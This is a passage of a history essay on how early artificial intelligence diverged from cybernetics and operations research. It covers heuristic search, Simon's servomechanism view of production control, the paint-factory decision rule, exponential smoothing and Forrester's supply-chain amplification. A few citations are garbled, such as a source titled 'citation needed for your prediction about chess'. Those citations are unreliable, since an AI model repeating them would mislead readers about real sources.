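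Minsky argued for this kind of knowledge in his survey. A full search would involve about 10⁴⁰ moves in checkers and about 10¹²⁰ in chess, too many for any improvement in hardware to make possible. He praised Ashby's discussion of the search problem but doubted the value of ultrastability, which he thought "little more than the property of a machine to search until something stops it".

Minsky also examined hill-climbing, in which a machine makes a small change, keeps it if the result improves, and continues in the same direction. The Widrow–Hoff rule is a version of this that goes down a slope of error. Minsky liked that the effort of finding the right direction grows only in proportion to the number of settings. But on hard problems, he argued, most small changes make no difference and a few make an enormous one, so the machine wanders on a plateau with nothing to guide it. Changing one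 sign in Ashby's trigonometric equation, for example, makes it false and does not show which sign to change next. He still thought hill-climbing was useful, and expected an intelligent machine to need many mechanisms arranged in levels, with simple climbing on some of them.

This was a serious technical objection to relying on feedback alone, and Minsky had tried the alternative himself. He had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets and had written his doctoral thesis on them. He later said that Ray Solomonoff's paper on learning with symbols, which he saw at Dartmouth, "completely replaced" his older approach. He said this in a tribute to Solomonoff, where he may have been generous, but his publications show that the change was real. McCarthy also dropped an early approach. As a student he proposed to von Neumann that a brain and its surroundings could be represented as two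 automata. Von Neumann urged him to write it up, but McCarthy could see no way to represent knowledge in the structure of an automaton.

The founders of artificial intelligence left cybernetics because they came to think that intelligence depends on knowledge and that symbols were the way to write knowledge down. Programmable computers let them act on this view but did not by themselves force the split. Computers could prove theorems, but they could just as readily simulate nerve nets, as Rochester was doing on IBM's machines.

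### Avoiding Wiener

McCarthy wrote in the same review that one of his reasons for inventing the term "artificial intelligence" was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought cybernetics was misguided in concentrating on analog feedback, which works with continuously varying quantities such as voltages. He also wanted to avoid having to either treat Wiener as a "guru" or argue with him.

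This frank admission is one of several accounts McCarthy gave of the name. In 1987 he explained it by his disappointment with *Automata Studies* and did not mention Wiener. In 2007 he told Nilsson that he had to call the project something, and that he had a vague feeling of having heard the phrase before. These accounts are compatible, but nothing from 1955 shows how much Wiener influenced the choice. McCarthy's dislike of analog feedback was in any case as much a technical judgement as a personal one.

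Wiener's personality also explains little about anyone other than McCarthy. Newell and Simon called their work "complex information processing" for years after Dartmouth, so they went their own way without McCarthy's label. Minsky, who knew Wiener, told McCarthy that Wiener had not influenced him because he disagreed with Wiener's ideas, but he acknowledged the influence of McCulloch and Pitts. The Dartmouth organisers invited the cyberneticians Ashby and Bigelow, so they probably did not mean to exclude the field.

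### Departments and money

Newell noticed that people who thought in terms of continuous systems ended up in electrical engineering departments, while those in artificial intelligence ended up in computer science. At first computer science departments dealt almost entirely with software, so people who built adaptive circuits did not fit in.

Computer science departments came too late to have started the split. Carnegie and Stanford did not set up theirs until 1965, the year in which Newell thought the separation was complete. One of the field's first homes was MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics. In 1958 McCarthy and Minsky met its head, Jerome Wiesner, in a corridor and told him they wanted a room, a secretary, two programmers and a key punch for an artificial intelligence project. Wiesner offered them six graduate students as well. Minsky published his survey in a journal for radio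 engineers, and Newell and Simon worked in a business school.

Separate departments made the division last, because new researchers trained in one kind or the other. By Newell's account, anyone in computer science who also knew traditional pattern recognition counted as interdisciplinary. Haigh adds that during the 1960s the leaders of artificial intelligence deliberately drew boundaries that excluded some of what they had inherited from cybernetics. They had the standing to do this, since Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon were four of the eleven people who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in its first decade.

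The money for artificial intelligence came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a branch of the Defense Department. According to McCarthy, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, then an adviser to the air force, argued around 1960 that the military was building large command systems without supporting the science behind them. ARPA offered to create an office to support that science if Licklider would run it, which he did from 1962. He and his successors counted artificial intelligence among the relevant subjects and hardly consulted the scientific establishment. McCarthy thought the field would have grown much more slowly if its founders had had to win over committees of physicists, biologists and electrical engineers.

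Before ARPA's money arrived, the two sides had largely the same patrons. Minsky's survey acknowledges support from the army, the air force and the Office of Naval Research, which had also backed Rosenblatt, Widrow and Pask. ARPA did not cause the disagreement, because by 1962 McCarthy had coined the name "artificial intelligence", Minsky had given up nerve nets, and Minsky's criticism of ultrastability was in print. But ARPA's money could well have decided which side grew. McCarthy gives no figures for that, but he draws a comparison with Europe, where artificial intelligence long relied on what the established sciences left over. He wrote that new PhDs there could not start their own research, and that laboratory heads were often older people who had made their reputations in other fields.

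## What did early artificial intelligence owe to operations research?

Operations research, like cybernetics, was an older field close to artificial intelligence in 1956. The historian of economics Philip Mirowski argued in 2003 that artificial intelligence began as a split from operations research, led by people who were dissatisfied with its methods. On Mirowski's account, operations research had some successes by the mid-1950s but risked becoming a specialised service on a par with accountancy. Newell and Simon wanted to help generals and chief executives, whose problems were seldom stated as equations. Mirowski complained that Pamela McCorduck's popular history of artificial intelligence, *Machines Who Think* (1979), had left out nearly all of this.

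### The evidence for a split

Mirowski's most direct evidence comes from the programmer J. C. Shaw, who worked with Newell and Simon to write the Logic Theorist, the theorem-proving program that Newell and Simon took to Dartmouth. Shaw told McCorduck in 1975 that he had seen artificial intelligence as "a way of going beyond the limits of operations research". He was recalling events from about twenty years earlier, but Newell and Simon had told an audience of operations researchers much the same in 1957.

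Mirowski also points to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, that worked for the air force. It was the main American centre of operations research and, by his account, had the densest concentration of programmers in the world in the early 1950s. Newell went there after a year of graduate mathematics at Princeton. His early work included experiments on how people ran an air defence centre, and he co-wrote a paper on them that *Management Science* published in 1959.

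Newell got computers, colleagues and problems from RAND, but not the idea of heuristics, the rules of thumb that became central to his programs. In a memoir of Newell on the National Academy of Sciences website (2024), Simon traced the idea to the mathematician George Pólya, whose book *How to Solve It* (1945) had introduced both men to guided search. Simon thought this shared interest was one reason they got on so quickly when they met in 1952.

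Mirowski also argues that artificial intelligence found its first university homes in places such as business schools. This is true of Newell and Simon, who worked at the business school of the Carnegie Institute of Technology. The bibliography of *Historical Roots of the A Behavioral Theory of the Firm Model*, a history of research at that school, includes work on blending aviation fuel by linear programming and a rule for scheduling production that Simon wrote with two economists. It also includes the dissertations of two early researchers in artificial intelligence, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman. Feigenbaum wrote about how people learn words and Feldman about how they predict which of two things will happen next, so some of the business school's work was psychology.

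The military sponsors are weaker evidence of a debt to operations research. Mirowski regards Licklider's office at ARPA and Marvin Denicoff's at the Office of Naval Research as the operations research arms of their organisations, and says that both men presented artificial intelligence as an aid to command, decisions and logistics. That explains why the armed forces funded the field. But Licklider took up the ARPA post in 1962, six years after Dartmouth, so his reasons for funding the field can't explain how it began.

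Mirowski notes how much the search methods of early programs resemble game theory, which operations researchers also used. A chess program that assumes its opponent will make the most damaging reply, and chooses its own move accordingly, follows the same rule as a player in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Newell had encountered game theory at Princeton, so he plausibly took the idea directly from it. For other programmers, the resemblance alone doesn't show whether they did the same.

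### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

On 14 November 1957 Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The society's journal printed it the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving*, which presented it as joint work with Newell (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon and Newell called a problem well-structured if someone can state it explicitly in numbers and solve it by a known method that a computer can carry out in a reasonable time. The workshop's choice between tables and chairs was a problem of this kind.

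Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints their examples of the ways a problem can be ill-structured. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy is looking for words instead of numbers, and someone judging a school system has only a vague goal. In many other cases the goal is clear, but there is no practical algorithm, meaning a procedure that guarantees a solution. Simon told the audience that operations research had so far had more to do with "the factory manager and the production-scheduling clerk" than with the vice-president.

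The remedy was heuristic search. A program starts from some state, such as a set of axioms or an unfinished plan, and tries steps that lead to other states. It uses rules of thumb to choose which step to try next and to estimate whether a new state is closer to the goal. Simon admitted that there were still very few successful examples. Besides the Logic Theorist, he mentioned a program that designed small electric motors from customers' specifications, one that played checkers fairly well and one that composed music on the University of Illinois's computer.

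Heuristic search is a good way to handle problems that lack an algorithm, but a much poorer way to handle vague goals, because the program still needs some way to recognise a better state. For example, a rule of thumb can't help find a better school system if nobody can say what makes one better than another.

### Balancing an assembly line

Suppose that making a product takes six jobs. Jobs A and B take 4 minutes each, and C, D, E and F take 3 minutes each. C and D have to come after A, and E and F after B. The factory wants to finish one product every 10 minutes, so no workstation can have more than 10 minutes of work. What is the smallest number of stations the factory needs?

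The work adds up to 20 minutes, so the line needs at least two stations. Linear programming may not find the plan, because it may split a job into fractions. Fox's *Reflections on the Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Operations Research* describes the same difficulty in scheduling jobs on a machine. An exact method has to search through ways of assigning whole jobs, and Jackson's *A Computing Procedure for a Line Balancing Problem* (1956) does this by enumeration. In the example, there are only three ways to fill the first station so that no other permitted job fits.

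| First station | Work left for later stations | Stations needed |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, D (10 minutes) | B, E, F (10 minutes) | 2 |
| B, E, F (10 minutes) | A, C, D (10 minutes) | 2 |
| A, B (8 minutes) | C, D, E, F (12 minutes) | 3 |

The exact method finds a plan with two stations and proves that no plan has fewer. A simple heuristic is to give each station the longest permitted job that still fits. It chooses A and then B, which leaves 2 minutes that no other job fits, and ends up with a workable plan that uses three stations. The heuristic is not guaranteed to find the fewest stations, but the manager can compare its answer with the minimum of two and see that it is at most one station too many.

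The heuristic becomes more attractive as the line gets longer. Seventy jobs that can come in any order form 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹, different sets. Rules about job order and ways of discarding sets reduce the number an exact method has to examine, but that number can still grow far too fast. For seventy jobs, the longest-job heuristic needs only a few thousand comparisons.

Tonge's work on assembly-line balancing is a clear case of a method passing from artificial intelligence into management science. In *A Heuristic Program for Assembly Line Balancing* (1960), Tonge aimed for a plan that was "acceptable, though not necessarily optimum". Tonge's *Summary of a Heuristic Line Balancing Procedure* describes the work as a test, on a typical industrial problem, of the techniques behind the Logic Theorist and a chess program. Tonge's program first grouped related jobs to simplify the problem. It then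 assigned the groups to stations, splitting a group only when necessary, and finally moved jobs between stations to even out the work. Newell later counted assembly-line balancing among the difficult tasks of early artificial intelligence, alongside chess and theorem-proving.

Better analysis was also a serious rival to heuristics. In 1960 the logician Hao Wang published a theorem-proving program that did much better than the Logic Theorist because it used results from mathematical logic. According to Newell, researchers in artificial intelligence replied that they wanted to know how people solve such problems. That is a reasonable aim in psychology, but a factory manager using operations research wants the better plan.

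### The four predictions

Simon also told the banquet audience what computers would do within ten years.

| Prediction for 1967 | When it came true |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra |
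| Critics will find considerable aesthetic value in a computer's music | No agreed date, though in 1997 an audience in Oregon took a program's imitation of Bach for the real thing |
| Most theories in psychology will be programs, or qualitative statements about programs | Not literally, but by 1967 many psychologists saw people as processors of information |

The chess prediction came true thirty years late, and the theorem prediction nearly as late, even if the Robbins conjecture counts as important. On a generous reading, the prediction about psychology came closest to its deadline. In an email exchange with Rapaport (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He was right about the direction in which computers were going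 but wrong about the timing.

Richard Bellman objected at once. He was the RAND mathematician who had developed dynamic programming, which solves a sequence of decisions by working out the value of each state. *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (Bellman, 1958), a letter to the journal, offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. The name seems to be a joke about the "principle of optimality" on which dynamic programming rests. In their *Reply*, Simon and Newell took Bellman to mean that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Newell and Bellman both had ties to RAND, so this was partly a quarrel among colleagues about what operations research should promise.

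### Side by side, then apart

Simon (1987), in *Two Heads Are Better than One*, recalled that in the decade after 1955 people applied the tools of both fields side by side to management problems. "After about 1960, AI and OR went their separate ways", he wrote, and later generations in each field knew little of the other's techniques. The two periods overlap, which suggests that the fields separated gradually. Tonge's program and Geoffrey Clarkson's simulation of how a bank's trust officer chooses investments, published as a book in 1962, both date from the years of collaboration.

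Simon dates the separation more clearly than he explains it. Newell's history suggests one cause, although it is about computer science. Engineers expected a programmer to analyse a problem fully and then program the best solution, so a program full of unanalysed rules of thumb looked odd or even frivolous to them. Operations researchers, who prided themselves on finding the optimum, had at least as much reason to think so. From the mid-1960s many researchers in artificial intelligence also turned to small artificial puzzles, such as how a monkey could reach some bananas, to study common sense. This shift came too late to have started the separation, but it gave managers less reason to take an interest in the field.

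Newell listed more than thirty disputes in the history of artificial intelligence, including those that divided it from cybernetics and linguistics, but he described none as dividing it from operations research. Since he had been central to the relationship between the two fields, the omission is evidence against a dramatic break. It fits better with Simon's account, in which the two groups trained their students separately and lost touch.

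In October 1986, in a plenary address to a joint meeting of the American operations research and management science societies in Miami, Simon urged the profession to adopt the tools of artificial intelligence for the ill-structured decisions of top management. He had made the same proposal in Pittsburgh almost thirty years earlier. Fordyce (2025), who was in the audience, remembers in *A bit of History in Simon's Article* that Peter Norden of IBM persuaded Simon to publish the address.

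Fox, who worked at Simon's university, thought it was time to drop the distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Operations researchers used rules of thumb too, for example to decide which waiting job a machine should take next. ISIS, an artificial intelligence program for scheduling factories, used dynamic programming to calculate when each operation could start and finish, and then searched for a detailed schedule. It worked well when the factory had enough capacity, but did no better than a human scheduler when many jobs competed for the same machines.

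### McCarthy and Minsky

Mirowski's thesis holds for Newell, Simon and Shaw, who were openly trying to extend operations research, but it fits McCarthy and Minsky badly. According to the National Academy of Sciences (2024) memoir of McCarthy, he spent his early years at Stanford working on differential equations before joining Dartmouth's mathematics department. His later work on common sense relied on mathematical logic (Computer History Museum). In *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1988) listed the ways to pursue machine intelligence as imitating the nervous system, studying human psychology and understanding the common-sense world, and did not include management decisions.

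Mirowski argues that McCarthy and Minsky both began with close ties to von Neumann, whom he counts as a major figure in American operations research. But von Neumann worked on many subjects, and McCarthy had approached him about automata. Minsky acknowledged a debt to McCulloch and Pitts, which connects him to cybernetics.

McCarthy took the idea of having programs work on lists of symbols from Newell, Simon and Shaw, of the RAND and Carnegie group, and developed it into Lisp. This was a programming technique and had no particular connection to management. Operations research may also have influenced the field's vocabulary. Minsky described the subject of his 1961 survey as "heuristic programming", a name that Newell thought partly echoed linear and dynamic programming.

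## How did feedback theory enter operations research?

Before Simon urged operations researchers to use heuristics, he had brought planners the engineers' theory of the servomechanism. In 1949 the air force and the Bureau of the Budget paid Carnegie's business school to study how firms should adjust production when outside demand changes, as it would in a war. According to Klein's *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies at the Carnegie Institute*, some of the team worked on linear programming, while Simon and Charles Holt, an engineer turned economist, took up feedback, which they saw as the opposite approach. They hoped feedback would help firms adjust to demand as it came instead of predicting it first.

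### The factory as a servomechanism

Simon (1952), in *On the Application of Servomechanism Theory in the Study of Production Control*, treated a factory making one product as a device that holds a stock of finished goods at a target level. Customers' orders reduce the stock and production adds to it. A decision rule sets the rate of production by comparing the stock with the target. Raju (1965), in *Application of Feed Back Control Theory in Production and Inventory Control*, drew on Simon's paper and worked through several possible rules.

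Suppose the factory produces 2 units a week for every unit missing from stock, and customers order 10 units a week. Production matches orders only when 5 units are missing, so the factory has a permanent shortage of 5. A manager could instead keep raising production as long as there is a shortage. This removes the permanent shortage, but production is still running faster than orders when the stock reaches its target, so the stock overshoots. It then swings above and below the target forever.

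The cure is to respond to the speed at which the shortage is changing as well as to its size. If E is the shortage, the rate of production then changes at the rate aE + bE′, where E′ is the speed at which the shortage is growing and a and b are constants. With steady orders, a shortage that varies as e^(rt) has to satisfy

r² + br + a = 0

The loop is stable if every solution for r has a negative real part, because the shortage then dies away. With a = 2 and b = 3, the solutions are −1 and −2, so the loop is stable. With a = 4 and b = 0, they are 2i and −2i, so the shortage swings endlessly, as before. Control engineers used the Laplace transform to turn equations about rates of change into algebra like this, and Simon introduced it to economists for the same purpose.

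Stability is only a minimum requirement, and Simon also wanted to compare the costs of stable rules. Steady production is cheaper than fluctuating production, but if production stays steady while orders vary, the stock has to absorb the difference. Raju supposes that orders rise and fall in a regular wave and that the cost is

C₁ × (swing in production)² + C₂ × (swing in stock)²

If orders swing by A either side of their average at a frequency w, the cheapest swing in production is A × C₂/(C₁w² + C₂). The table shows the results when A is 10 units a week and the cost constants C₁ and C₂ are both 1.

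| Length of the cycle in orders | Best swing in production | Resulting swing in stock |
|---|---|---|
| 63 weeks | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 6.3 weeks | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4.4 days | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The factory should follow slow changes in demand and let the stock absorb quick ones. Raju concedes that a sensible manager might have guessed this, but the theory also defines how slow a change must be for the factory to follow it.

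Simon and Holt applied the method to a truck assembly plant of the White Motor Company. The method did not spread quickly. *The Control of Inventories and Production Rates* (Simon and Holt, 1954) reported that industry had so far made little use of rules for changing conditions, although it was using some of the older rules that assumed constant conditions.

### Orders already on the way

Most warehouses check their stock at intervals rather than continuously, and their orders take time to arrive. Herbert Vassian, who worked for the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, analysed this case in *Application of Discrete Variable Servo Theory to Inventory Control* (1955), using servomechanism theory for discrete time steps.

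Suppose a warehouse's regular deliveries match its regular sales, until one unexpected sale leaves it 8 units short. Because of a delay, orders take two weeks to arrive instead of one. Each week, the manager could order the whole shortage or only the part not already on order.

| Week | Shortage if the manager ignores orders on the way | New order | Shortage if the manager subtracts them | New order |
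|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −8 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −8 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

A negative order means cutting 8 units from the regular delivery. In the left-hand columns the manager orders the same 8 units twice, ends up with 8 too many, cuts deliveries twice, and is 8 short again by week 6. The numbers are the same as for the ship's steering gear with a gain of 1 and a delay of one step. Subtracting orders already on the way stops the swing without slowing the correction, because the manager counts each order as soon as it goes out. Lowering the gain would also stop the swing, but the shortage would last longer.

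Bessler and Zehna, in *Servomechanisms, Exponential Smoothing, and a Multiechelon Inventory Problem*, follow Vassian and give the general rule:

new order = forecast sales until the new order arrives − stock in hand − orders on the way

Stock in hand here means stock above a safety level. Once the manager places the order, the stock and the orders on the way add up to the sales forecast. By the time the new order arrives, so have all the earlier ones, and customers have taken what they wanted. The stock left over is therefore the forecast minus actual sales. The ordering rule adds no swings, so only forecasting errors move the stock away from its safety level.

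Vassian proved that the rule he derived minimizes the variance of stock under the conditions he set. He also called it "obvious", and noted that some firms in roughly this situation already used it. In this case, feedback theory showed managers why one of their existing rules was better than the others, and how much of the remaining fluctuation was due to their forecasts.

### A rule for a paint factory

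In 1952 the Office of Naval Research took over as the main sponsor of the Carnegie work. Holt led the project with a core team of Simon, the economist Franco Modigliani and, later, John Muth. They chose a paint factory of the Pittsburgh Plate Glass Company at Springdale, which made about 1,500 regular items and supplied 27 warehouses and stores. Each month its managers had to decide how much to produce and how many people to employ, without knowing what customers would order.

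The team assumed that every cost was quadratic, rising with the square of the distance from some best level. They thought this fairly realistic for stocks, since too much paint takes up storage and too little leads to rushed small batches and late deliveries. The assumption also came directly from the servomechanism work. Simon had asked what kind of cost would make the engineers' linear equations give the best possible plan, and Klein describes how he worked backwards from the equations to a quadratic cost, which she calls "reverse engineering".

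A quadratic cost leads to a linear rule because the slope of a squared term is linear. Suppose a factory made 100 units last month and expects to sell 140 this month. Changing production to P costs (P − 100)², and producing more or less than expected sales costs 3(P − 140)². The total cost is lowest where its slope, 2(P − 100) + 6(P − 140), is zero, so the factory should make 130 units. With the same cost formulas, the best production is always a quarter of last month's production plus three-quarters of expected sales. A clerk can use that rule every month without solving the problem again.

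Uncertain sales don't change the answer. If sales are equally likely to be 120 or 160, the average of (P − sales)² is (P − 140)² + 400. The 400 is the same whatever the factory produces, so the best decision is the same as if sales were certain to be 140. Simon proved that this holds for plans covering many months, and called it certainty equivalence. The planner needs only a forecast of average sales, not the probability of every possible level.

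The result depends on the quadratic cost. If each unit short costs 3 dollars and each unit left over costs 1, a planner facing sales of 120 or 160 should make 160, although the average is 140. Athans and Chow (1972), in *Introduction to Stochastic Control Theory and Economic Systems*, point out that the result also fails when the parameters of the model are random. For example, if nobody knows how much each worker will produce, hiring more workers makes total output less predictable, so the uncertainty depends on the decision.

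Holt, Modigliani and Simon published the method in 1955 in *A Linear Decision Rule for Production and Employment Scheduling*. The paint factory's rule for production was a sum of these terms, in the team's units of paint:

| Quantity | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Orders expected this month | 0.463 |
| Orders expected next month | 0.234 |
| Orders expected the month after | 0.111 |
| Orders expected in each of the nine months after that | Between 0.046 and −0.010 |
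| Workforce at the end of last month | 0.993 |
| Stock at the end of last month | −0.464 |
| Constant | 153 |

The stock term in the production rule is ordinary negative feedback. Each unit missing from stock raises production by 0.464 units, so the factory tries to make up a little under half of a shortage in one month. Expected orders let the factory act before an error appears, which a plain servomechanism can't do. A second rule set the workforce, starting from 0.743 times the previous month's workforce. Working out the constants took about three hours with a desk calculator, and applying the rules took five minutes a month.

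The team compared six years of the factory's actual results with what the rules would have done, and concluded that the rules would have cut costs by 8.5 per cent a year. That figure comes from a calculation on past data, not from a trial of the rules in the factory. It also depends on the estimated costs. In 1958 the team reported that using estimates double or half the correct values would raise the resulting costs by only 11 per cent. They presented this as a sign of robustness, which it is, but if both percentages refer to the same costs, an error that large would eliminate the saving.

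### Forecasting by correcting errors

Certainty equivalence reduced the forecasting problem to one number per product per month, but the factory had hundreds of products. The team found a cheap way to forecast them in November 1956, when Robert G. Brown, who worked at the same consulting firm as Vassian, spoke at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America. Brown's method, exponential smoothing, corrects the last forecast by a fixed fraction of its error:

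new forecast = old forecast + w × (actual sales − old forecast)

If the forecast is 100, sales jump to 120 and stay there, and w is 0.2, the next forecasts are 104, 107.2 and 109.8. The error shrinks by a fifth each time, as it would in a steering gear with a gain of 0.2. The forecast is also a weighted average of all past sales, with weights of 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and so on, starting with the most recent. The clerk doesn't need to keep records of those sales, because the old forecast already includes them.

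This equation is the Widrow–Hoff rule for a machine with one weight and an input that is always 1. Brown used it in the late 1940s, well before Adaline, in computers that controlled depth charges for the navy. Widrow and Hoff arrived at their rule through work on signals, so neither group needed the other's result.

Holt visited Brown early in 1957, and by April had extended the method to sales with trends and seasons. Peter Winters, a graduate student, wrote a program to compare it with other forecasting methods of the time and found it more accurate. Muth (1960) then did for smoothing what Simon had done for the quadratic cost, showing that the simple rule is best when sales combine lasting random shifts with random blips that affect only one period. The weight w is the fraction of each error that the rule treats as a lasting shift.

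The choice of w also affects the stock. Bessler and Zehna calculated this effect for the ordering rule above. In one example, sales vary randomly around an average of 16 a period, with a variance of 16, and four full periods pass between the period when an order is placed and the period when it arrives.

| Forecast | Variance of stock | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The true average, if the manager knew it | 80 | 8.9 |
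| Exponential smoothing with w = 0.2 | 124 | 11.2 |
| Last period's sales (w = 1) | 480 | 21.9 |

An earlier simulation of the same example had looked alarming because after 900 periods the stock still ranged from 35 units below its safety level to 27 above. The calculation shows that swings of about this size are expected. A small w is best when average sales are constant, but it also makes the forecast slow to follow a real change. Wiener and Bigelow had faced a similar choice in predicting the paths of aircraft.

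### Forrester's supply chain

Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer, worked on servomechanisms during the war and then on digital computers before moving to MIT's management school in 1956. He presented his approach in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1958 and in the book *Industrial Dynamics* (1961). He simulated a supply chain rather than a single warehouse, with retailers ordering from distributors, distributors from a factory warehouse, and the warehouse from the factory. In the book's best-known simulation, a lasting 10 per cent rise in retail sales pushed factory output more than 40 per cent above its old level before output fell back.

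The ordering rule from the paint-factory years is enough to produce this effect. Suppose a retailer, a warehouse and a factory each use Vassian's rule, smooth their forecasts with w = 0.2 and order far enough ahead to cover five weeks. If sales exceed the forecast by 10, the weekly forecast rises by 2, so the forecast for five weeks rises by 10. The firm therefore orders enough to replace the week's sales, plus another 10. For simplicity, assume each order reaches the next firm in the same week, although the goods take longer.

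| | Before | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail sales | 100 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Retailer's orders | 100 | 120 | 118 | 116 | 115 |
| Warehouse's orders | 100 | 140 | 132 | 126 | 122 |
| Factory's production orders | 100 | 180 | 156 | 139 | 128 |

Each firm doubles the increase it sees, so 10 extra sales become 80 extra production orders, though no firm has made a mistake. The retailer has five orders on their way at any time, and once sales rise by 10, each of those orders has to grow by 10, so it eventually has to order an extra 50 units. The warehouse can't tell that this extra is temporary, so it plans as though retail demand had risen by 20. Forrester's firms spread their adjustments over more time, so his swings were gentler, but they had the same cause.

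Longer delays make the amplification worse. If each firm had to cover ten weeks instead of five, it would triple the increase. *Orders, Production, and Inventory Investment*, a study of business cycles, reaches the same conclusion from its own models, in which a longer wait for delivery is enough by itself to amplify the movement of orders. Information about actual sales helps. Bessler and Zehna simulated a depot that supplied two smaller stores for 200 periods. The depot's stock varied less when it forecast from the stores' own sales than when it had only their orders, which mixed sales with adjustments to stock.

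People inside a company can easily blame the wrong person for such swings. *A Modern Control Engineering Approach to System Dynamics* (Appiah and Coyle, 1983) describes a firm whose raw material stocks swung more and more wildly, although production varied only about half as much as orders. Suppliers complained, and colleagues questioned the competence of the manager who ordered the materials. Appiah and Coyle treated the swings as a fault in the ordering policy, which a designer could correct.

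Forrester disagreed with much of operations research about what a model is for. The Carnegie team had simplified a factory until they could calculate the best decision. Forrester kept delays, limits on capacity and other awkward features, and ran the model on a computer to see how it behaved under different policies. He therefore could not prove that a policy was the best one.

In *Management Science* in 1968, Igor Ansoff and Dennis Slevin objected that industrial dynamics lacked an objective, quantitative way to test its models, and Forrester replied in the same journal. He had long held that a model is valid only for some purpose, and that any formal test ultimately depends on someone's judgement that the test is appropriate. That is true of all tests, but it is a weak reason not to use them. A simulation that oscillates like a real company may do so for a different reason, just as a patient's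 tremor and a steering gear's hunting may have different causes. Forrester had a better argument for studying the chain as a whole, since every firm in the table above follows a rule that works well for its own stock.

Control engineers also criticized the approach Forrester had started. Appiah and Coyle thought it had missed powerful results in feedback theory, and they proposed to add them.

### Servomechanisms or cybernetics?

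Simon and Vassian both named servomechanisms in their titles, and they and their successors drew mostly on engineering sources. Klein traces the control literature that Simon and Holt used to wartime research on gun sights and predictors, and to a common mathematical language for control that Warren Weaver encouraged among the researchers. She cites MacColl's 1945 book, to which Wiener also referred his readers. Raju lists two textbooks on servomechanisms. Bessler and Zehna's six references include Vassian and several works on statistics, but nothing by Wiener or Ashby.

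Exponential smoothing has a similar history. American bombers carried gun sights that smoothed the gunner's movements in almost the same way. The gunner, the computer and the sight formed a feedback loop, much like those Wiener and Bigelow were studying at the time. Weaver's group was therefore a common source for both, and the documents don't show the methods passing from Wiener to Simon.

Simon's descriptions of the work show some signs of cybernetic thinking. In 1950 he defined a servomechanism as "a machine that has a purpose", such as keeping a house warm, which is very close to the argument of Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. His 1952 RAND paper was subtitled *A Study in the Theory of Organization*, so he evidently meant it to apply beyond truck plants. In 1955 Simon and his colleague William Cooper distinguished "rational" behaviour, which aims at the best position in a predicted future,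 from "adaptive" behaviour, which adjusts to whatever future arrives. Ashby could have accepted the second description for the homeostat. But the paint factory's rule was of the rational kind, with forecasts, a cost function and an optimum, and feedback was one of its fifteen terms.

By the early 1960s, writers in *Management Science* could take the engineering version of feedback theory for granted. In *A Random Walk Production-Inventory Policy*, Orr says that smoothing production and stocks had been "handled successfully as a problem in servomechanisms", then proposes a different policy. Broader ideas about communication were also reaching the field. In *Control in Large Organizations*, an address to the Institute of Management Sciences in Tokyo, Arrow (1963) described a manager as "an information channel of decidedly limited capacity". Ashby had made the same point with his example of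 a general and ten signallers, but Arrow credited the vocabulary to the statistical theory of communication.

Among this work, *Control as an Organizational Process*, also in *Management Science*, is the closest match to cybernetics. It examined how far "the theory of self-regulating systems" applies to human organisations by studying one industrial plant. Feedback about performance and objectives strongly influenced how executives scheduled routine work and reorganised their own jobs. The plant had many separate control loops instead of one central one, and this worked adequately for safety, where nobody could forecast the results of a decision with any accuracy.

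## Did operations research adopt cybernetics as a whole?

The researchers who brought feedback into production control wanted a technique, and they mostly left the study of brains, purpose and adaptation to others. A few operations researchers were interested in those subjects too. C. West Churchman and Russell Ackoff, two American philosophers who became prominent in operations research, published "Purposive Behavior and Cybernetics" in the sociology journal *Social Forces* in 1950 (*Publications of Russell L Ackoff*, 2006). The article shows early interest, but it was written for sociologists, so it doesn't show that operations research took up the subject.

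Stafford Beer is a much better test case for whether operations research adopted cybernetics, because he ran two large operational research groups in Britain and tried throughout his career to make cybernetics the theory behind such work.

### Cybor House

Beer left university after a year, served in the army, and in 1949 joined Samuel Fox, a Sheffield subsidiary of United Steel, where he set up an operational research group. He read Wiener's *Cybernetics* in 1950. From 1956 he headed an Operational Research and Cybernetics department for all of United Steel. It had more than seventy scientific staff and worked in a building he named Cybor House after the two subjects. In 1961 he left to found a consultancy, SIGMA (Science in General Management).

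Beer's early work at the steelworks was practical statistics. Pickering (2010), in *The Cybernetic Brain*, describes indices that compared how long a job should take with how long it took. Beer used the same ratio to correct forecasts. Suppose a formula gives 10 hours to roll a batch of steel, and recent batches have taken a quarter longer than it predicted. The planner forecasts 12.5 hours, without finding out whether old rollers or a slow crane caused the delay. This method feeds the formula's past errors back into new forecasts, much like exponential smoothing, and it works as long as the unknown causes stay roughly the same.

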